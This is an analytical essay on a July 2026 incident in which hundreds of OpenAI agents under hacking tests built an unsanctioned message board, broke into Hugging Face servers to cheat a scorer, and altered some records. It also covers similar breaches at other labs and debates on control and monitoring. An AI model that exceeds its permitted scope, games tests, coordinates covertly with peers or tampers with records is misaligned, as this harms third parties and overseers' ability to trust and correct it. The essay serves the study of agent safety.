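The coding agents that deleted databases were trying to do their own tasks. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers to cheat on a test, although many had noted in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). If much of it was new, older failures may be less useful as a guide for developers of more capable systems.

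### How the attack on Hugging Face came about

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using 898 exercises called ExploitGym. In each one, an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret text called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They copied four private code repositories and some private data.

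The trouble began in training, when agents received tasks that none of them could do as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the same service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The service didn't keep its users' activity separate, and OpenAI had given the agents a shared login.

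Training also rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it, submitted the copy and received a high reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and it believes the habit of leaving messages came from that training.

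OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when its own staff used them for coding, and much less in research runs like these. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI now knows what to look for. People had also noticed several signs at the time:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
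|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The work continues |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym test and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the shared service, and staff find that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
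| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data are affected |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigates and connects the two events the next day |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The rebuild therefore became an accidental experiment. It wiped the message board and closed a known weakness, but left the impossible tasks and the models' habits in place. The agents had a new message board running by 8 July.

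### What was familiar and what was new

Most of these causes have appeared earlier in AI's history. The copied program that earned a reward is a case of reward hacking, and the shared login is an ordinary security mistake. The May warning that never reached the right people resembles the legal advice that failed to stop Robodebt.

The agents' motive was also familiar. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool a scorer. They had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the exercises, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

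The number of agents and their cooperation were new. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, reports about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

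OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. Those agents had spent that time among others that were looking for ways to cheat, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do.

One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. A few considered telling a human what was going on, but METR found none that did.

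Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Reward hacking doesn't easily explain this, because an agent pursuing only a high score would have let others take the risk. But several volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

METR found that agents had altered records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Every alteration it found was a small, obvious test, and in the cases it saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. However, OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, but neither organisation explains the difference.

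METR's findings have limits too. OpenAI chose the period under review, and the investigation did not cover training or safeguards. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account. The apparent lack of interest in deceiving humans is therefore only weakly reassuring.

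### Breaches at other laboratories

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 22 published incidents in which agents exceeded or tried to exceed their permitted scope. Three involved Irregular, an outside company that tests models for several laboratories. During its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real system in April 2026, as did Google's Gemini in May and Meta's Muse Spark in July.

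In all three breaches, the test environment was open to the internet and the practice target coincided with a real one. This suggests a weakness in the test setup, though it doesn't prove that one mistake caused them all. A shared evaluator can spread a mistake to every laboratory that hires it, but it is also well placed to warn them. Anthropic disclosed its case only in July, and Google and Meta followed in August. An earlier warning might have prevented the later breaches.

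Gemini stopped each of its three intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An Anthropic research model also stopped its attack when it realised that the computer it had broken into was unrelated to its exercise. A test version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July. Several of its agents acted against real people and organisations after a badly configured prompt led them to the false conclusion that their exercise had no solution. In all seven incidents in the audit that involved more than one agent, the agents improvised a channel nobody had meant to provide.

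### How much do impossible tasks explain?

Bouke found six incidents in which the agent could not complete its task within the permitted scope. Another nine reports were unclear on this, so the true share of such incidents could be anywhere from 27% to 68%. The six include the UK case, where the agents wrongly believed that no solution existed. An agent's belief that it can't succeed may therefore matter as much as whether it can.

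The audit has no record of impossible tasks that agents quietly gave up on, so it can't show how much such tasks raise the risk. OpenAI's figures allow a better comparison. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. If agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and seven of the other 700 (1%). Bouke calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task, and the ratio is the same however many tasks they discussed.

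The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks can't be solved in the intended way, but only 22% had not been solved by any model. Some of the recorded solutions may have been cheats, since OpenAI's scoring didn't check for them.

Persistence makes an impossible task more dangerous. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out of its permitted scope and a 4% chance of giving up safely. If it can keep trying until one of these happens, it will break out in 1 / (1 + 4) of cases, or 20%. If the chance of giving up is only 0.1% per attempt, it will break out in 91% of cases. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up and that those allowed to reason for longer used the message board more.

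Giving agents a way to get out of a task can reduce cheating. In one experiment that Bouke cites, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of programming tasks with contradictory requirements, but on only 9% when it could refer the task to a human. Developers also have to check that such an option works, because the one in the Claude test failed.

In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let the agent have an effect outside its scope. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attempt that the environment blocks seldom becomes a published incident. Still, Bouke's simplest formula is useful for deciding what to repair:

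chance of a breach = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

The risk depends on how often an agent tries to get around its environment's security and how often it succeeds when it tries, so halving either one halves the risk. A more capable agent may try less often if developers train it well, but it will probably find openings that a weaker one would miss. An environment that was secure enough for last year's model can therefore be insecure for a newer one, even if nobody has changed it.

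### The case for continuity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread at the pace that people and institutions adapt, and that ordinary safety engineering can handle much of the risk. Monitoring, limited permissions and automatic stops don't require a machine to have perfect values. The Hugging Face attack supports their argument because the missing protections were of this kind. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers' agents could reduce attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

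The attack is harder to reconcile with another part of their argument. They expect that companies won't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. But OpenAI hadn't trusted its research model with any access to Hugging Face. The agents obtained that access themselves during a test of their capabilities.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a different reason to expect accidents rather than determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They divide a model's errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next:

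incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time. One always fails on the same 20 tasks out of 100, so its incoherence is zero. The other has a 20% chance of failing on each task. Its bias is 0.2 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16), or 80%.

The researchers found that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned and acted. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments but not others. If this pattern continues, a very capable system might cause something like an industrial accident without following any consistent plan.

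Parts of the July attack fit that description. Agents got in one another's way, made confident but wrong predictions, and did a lot of work that couldn't improve their scores. But hundreds also pursued the same mistaken aim for days. A group can be more coherent than its members if they share what works and drop what doesn't, so measurements of single models may understate how purposeful a group can be.

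### The case for discontinuity

Older systems didn't try to hide their failures. Epic's sepsis model, for example, missed patients at the same rate whether or not anyone was checking. If a system behaves well only when it detects a test, a thousand successful tests are almost no evidence of how it behaves in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this in emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but OpenAI's agents altered their records without being told to.

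Copies of one model also tend to share weaknesses, and METR estimates that about 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model. Using one copy to check another may therefore add little protection, because both might miss the same dangerous actions.

The third difference is speed. The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the first intrusion. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but most of those on the message board had stopped early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. Relying on a similar unexplained stop next time would be unwise. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a problem.

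### A rare coincidence?

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from other agents to coincide. Its remedies include stricter isolation, more monitoring and training against the behaviours it observed. Critics object that this response treats the attack as an ordinary engineering problem, and that removing these behaviours may leave the underlying tendency in place. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained more generally that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

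The critics are right that the conditions weren't independent. Impossible tasks encouraged agents to search more widely, and the search led them to the message board. Three independent conditions that each occur once in 100 cases will coincide once in a million. But if the first occurs once in 100 cases and each of the others then follows half the time, all three coincide once in 400 cases. Similar message boards had also been appearing since May, so it is doubtful that this incident was an outlier.

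Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, and her colleagues put more emphasis on what the agents achieved together. They conclude in their report that the agents reached several milestones as a group that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This matters for judging OpenAI's remedies, because one agent that finds a way out can share it with all the others.

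If a company runs 10,000 independent agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, at least one will almost certainly find it. Making each agent 100 times less likely to do so reduces the chance that any of them does to about 10%, but if the company later runs a million agents, success by at least one is almost certain again. Practical repairs are worth making, but they have to keep improving as the number of agents grows.

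OpenAI uses the word "outlier", but it also calls the attack a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models to reach similar abilities soon.

### Cause by cause

The table shows which causes of earlier failures apply to these incidents. "No precedent" means none of the older cases discussed so far involved the same behaviour.

| Cause | In more capable systems | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that training or tests didn't cover | Carries over | The message board was unlike the teamwork OpenAI had trained its models for |
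| Feedback loops | Changes form | Agents acted on one another's messages, and training reinforced unauthorised communication |
| Optimising a substitute for the goal | Carries over | Training rewarded a copied program, and agents attacked a company to satisfy a scorer |
| Failures of human supervision | Changes form | There was too much material to read, so investigators relied on an AI model |
| Exaggerated claims and unvalidated uses | Unclear | The attack involved no buyer, and OpenAI never offered the research model for sale |
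| Release before adequate testing | Changes form | The harm happened during testing |
| Software faults and wrong settings | Carries over | Unintended internet access played a part in 19 of the 22 audited incidents |
| Hostile users | Changes form | When one agent hesitated, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline |
| Slow detection | Carries over | Staff saw the first signs in May, but OpenAI stopped the tests only after 19 July |
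| Divided responsibility | Carries over | Warnings didn't reach the right leaders, and three laboratories used the same evaluator |
| Failure to recognise a hazard | Weakens | Gemini stopped when it recognised real targets, although many of OpenAI's agents recognised the limits and continued |
| Knowingly joining an attack as a group | No precedent | About 700 agents took part |
| Altering one's own records | No precedent | METR found alterations in about 7% of transcripts |

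There is little evidence that these causes weaken as systems become more capable. In the ROGUE-AI experiments, naming a hazard and its consequence greatly reduced the harm some models caused, so better recognition of hazards should prevent some accidents. It won't help if an agent understands the limit but has learned to put its task or other agents' requests first.

Researchers could learn more by recreating the setup of the July attack and changing one condition at a time. They could give the agents only solvable tasks, remove the message board, or provide a reliable way to give up, and then count how many agents still attacked an outside system. OpenAI has locked away the research model, and METR couldn't run it even during the investigation. Experiments with other models could still show which conditions matter, but they couldn't establish with certainty why the research model behaved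 as it did.
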